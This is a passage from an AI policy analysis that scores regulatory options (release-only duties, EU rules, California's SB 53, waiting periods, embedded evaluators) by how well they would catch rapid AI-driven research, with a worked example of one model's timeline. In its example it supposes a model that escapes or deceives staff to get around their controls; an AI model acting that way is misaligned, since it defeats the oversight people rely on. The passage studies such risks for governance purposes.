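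On **reach over an intelligence explosion**, release-only duties get 1 because they may begin after the dangerous period. Incident reports get 2 because they could reveal that a model has escaped, but not that an obedient one is making research ten times faster. Assessments get 3 because they could reveal that acceleration, though up to three months late and in the company's own words. Company duties also get 3 because they cover every successor model, however little computing it took to train, but their effect depends on what the law requires.

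Evaluators could notice an acceleration within days, but somebody else would have to act, so they get 4. A waiting period also gets 4 because it slows the process, even if only by months. Requiring permission before training could stop a large run, but a company could still improve an existing model through post-training or better ways of using it, so this gets 4 too.

The totals weight every column equally by choice. Evaluators take the lead once reach counts for more than one and a half times as much as each of the other columns. If reach counts double, they score 23, compared with 22 for release duties plus incident reports and 21 for release-only duties. The choice of starting point therefore depends a good deal on how seriously a legislature takes an intelligence explosion.

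The table also lists the options separately, but a waiting period would be very hard to enforce without someone inside the company. A legislature worried about an explosion could start with both incident reports and evaluators, then add a waiting period if the evaluators find that AI is doing most of the research.

### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue last year trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training ends on March 1, and employees start using the model for AI research on March 8. Forty firms get a preview to use in their ordinary business on June 1, and the public gets access on September 1.

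Some of the employees and some of the 40 firms are in the EU. The developer has signed the Code of Practice and sends California its confidential summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. The table shows the developer's duties on the three main dates.

| Rules | March 8: internal research use | June 1: preview | September 1: public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release-only, if partner access counts | Nothing | Tests and safety report | Update if the model has changed enough |
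| Release-only, if only public access counts | Nothing | Nothing | Tests and safety report |
| EU, narrow reading | Nothing on this date | Documentation, risk assessment and Model Report | Update if changes undermine the safety case |
| EU, wide reading | Documentation, risk assessment and Model Report | Update if changes undermine the safety case | Update if changes undermine the safety case |
| SB 53 | Framework already applies; summary due March 31 | Transparency report | New report if the model is substantially different |
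| 14-day wait | Research use illegal until March 15 | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| 60-day wait | Research use illegal until April 30 | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| 90-day wait | Research use illegal until May 30 | Nothing more | Nothing more |

Under release-only rules, employees use the model for 85 days before any duty begins, or for 177 days if a preview doesn't count as a release. If AI could do all the research and the first doubling in software efficiency took three months, as in the earlier calculation, 85 days would allow a little under one doubling and 177 days would allow about two.

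The two EU readings are also 85 days apart. The wide reading assumes that building the next commercial model is essential to providing a product, so the exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply. Even on the narrow reading, the developer has to start some of the work before June, because the Code requires assessments during development.

The EU notice about computing power is due even earlier. If training began on December 1 and ran at a steady speed, the model passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations around December 5 and California's 10²⁶ on January 15. The developer knew from the start that it would pass the EU threshold, so its notice was due by December 15 at the latest.

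SB 53 does better than a release-only rule here, partly by luck. California receives a summary covering internal use on March 31, 23 days after that use began. If the developer had sent a summary on March 7, the next one would have been due on June 7, six days after the preview began. The framework might require an assessment around March 8, but only if the developer considers the research use "extensive".

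Now suppose that on April 10 the developer discovers that, outside any test, the model has deceived staff to get around their controls, in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The developer must report this to California by April 25. Under release-only rules, it doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company before June, or even September.

The developer had already planned to wait seven days, so the 14-day wait delays the research by only a week, the 60-day wait by 53 days and the 90-day wait by 83. Under the 90-day wait, employees get the model for research just two days before the 40 firms do. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would delay the research until December 1, three months after the public release.

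annawang's scheme gives a slightly different result because the wait starts when the developer files a hash. If the developer had filed a late checkpoint on February 1, a 60-day wait would let employees use that version from April 2, four weeks before they could use the finished model.

If the developer cancels the preview and the public release, the duties due on June 1 and September 1 disappear under release-only rules and the narrow reading of EU law. SB 53 still requires the framework, summaries and incident reports, but no transparency report. The waiting periods and the duties under the wide reading of EU law apply as before. A legislature that wants to cover a model nobody sells should test its draft on this version of the example first.

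### Signs that the trigger is failing

Under a release trigger, the most useful figure to watch is the number of days between first internal use and the first legal duty, which was 85 in the example. If it grows from one model to the next, the law is covering less of what the company does with its models. But this figure doesn't cover models that are never released.

If journalists or victims describe break-ins but the regulator has received no incident reports, either companies are hiding incidents or the legal definition is too narrow, as it seems to have been for the attack on Hugging Face. If a company replaces its best model twice while the text of its confidential assessments barely changes from quarter to quarter, the assessments have probably become a formality.

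Duties placed on a company fail when the work moves to another firm. A developer might pay a separate firm to train its models, or split its research among affiliates that each stay under the spending limit. Embedded evaluators are becoming less useful if they learn of a new model only after employees have started using it, or if a growing number leave to work for the companies they evaluate.

A developer can appear to comply with a waiting period while avoiding it. It may describe each new model as only slightly better than the last so that no wait applies, ask for emergency exceptions every month, or label ordinary research as safety work. An auditor could check for mislabeled research by comparing how much computing power goes to "safety testing" during the wait and afterwards. If the testing nearly stops on day 61 but the same employees continue the same projects, the work was probably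 ordinary research.
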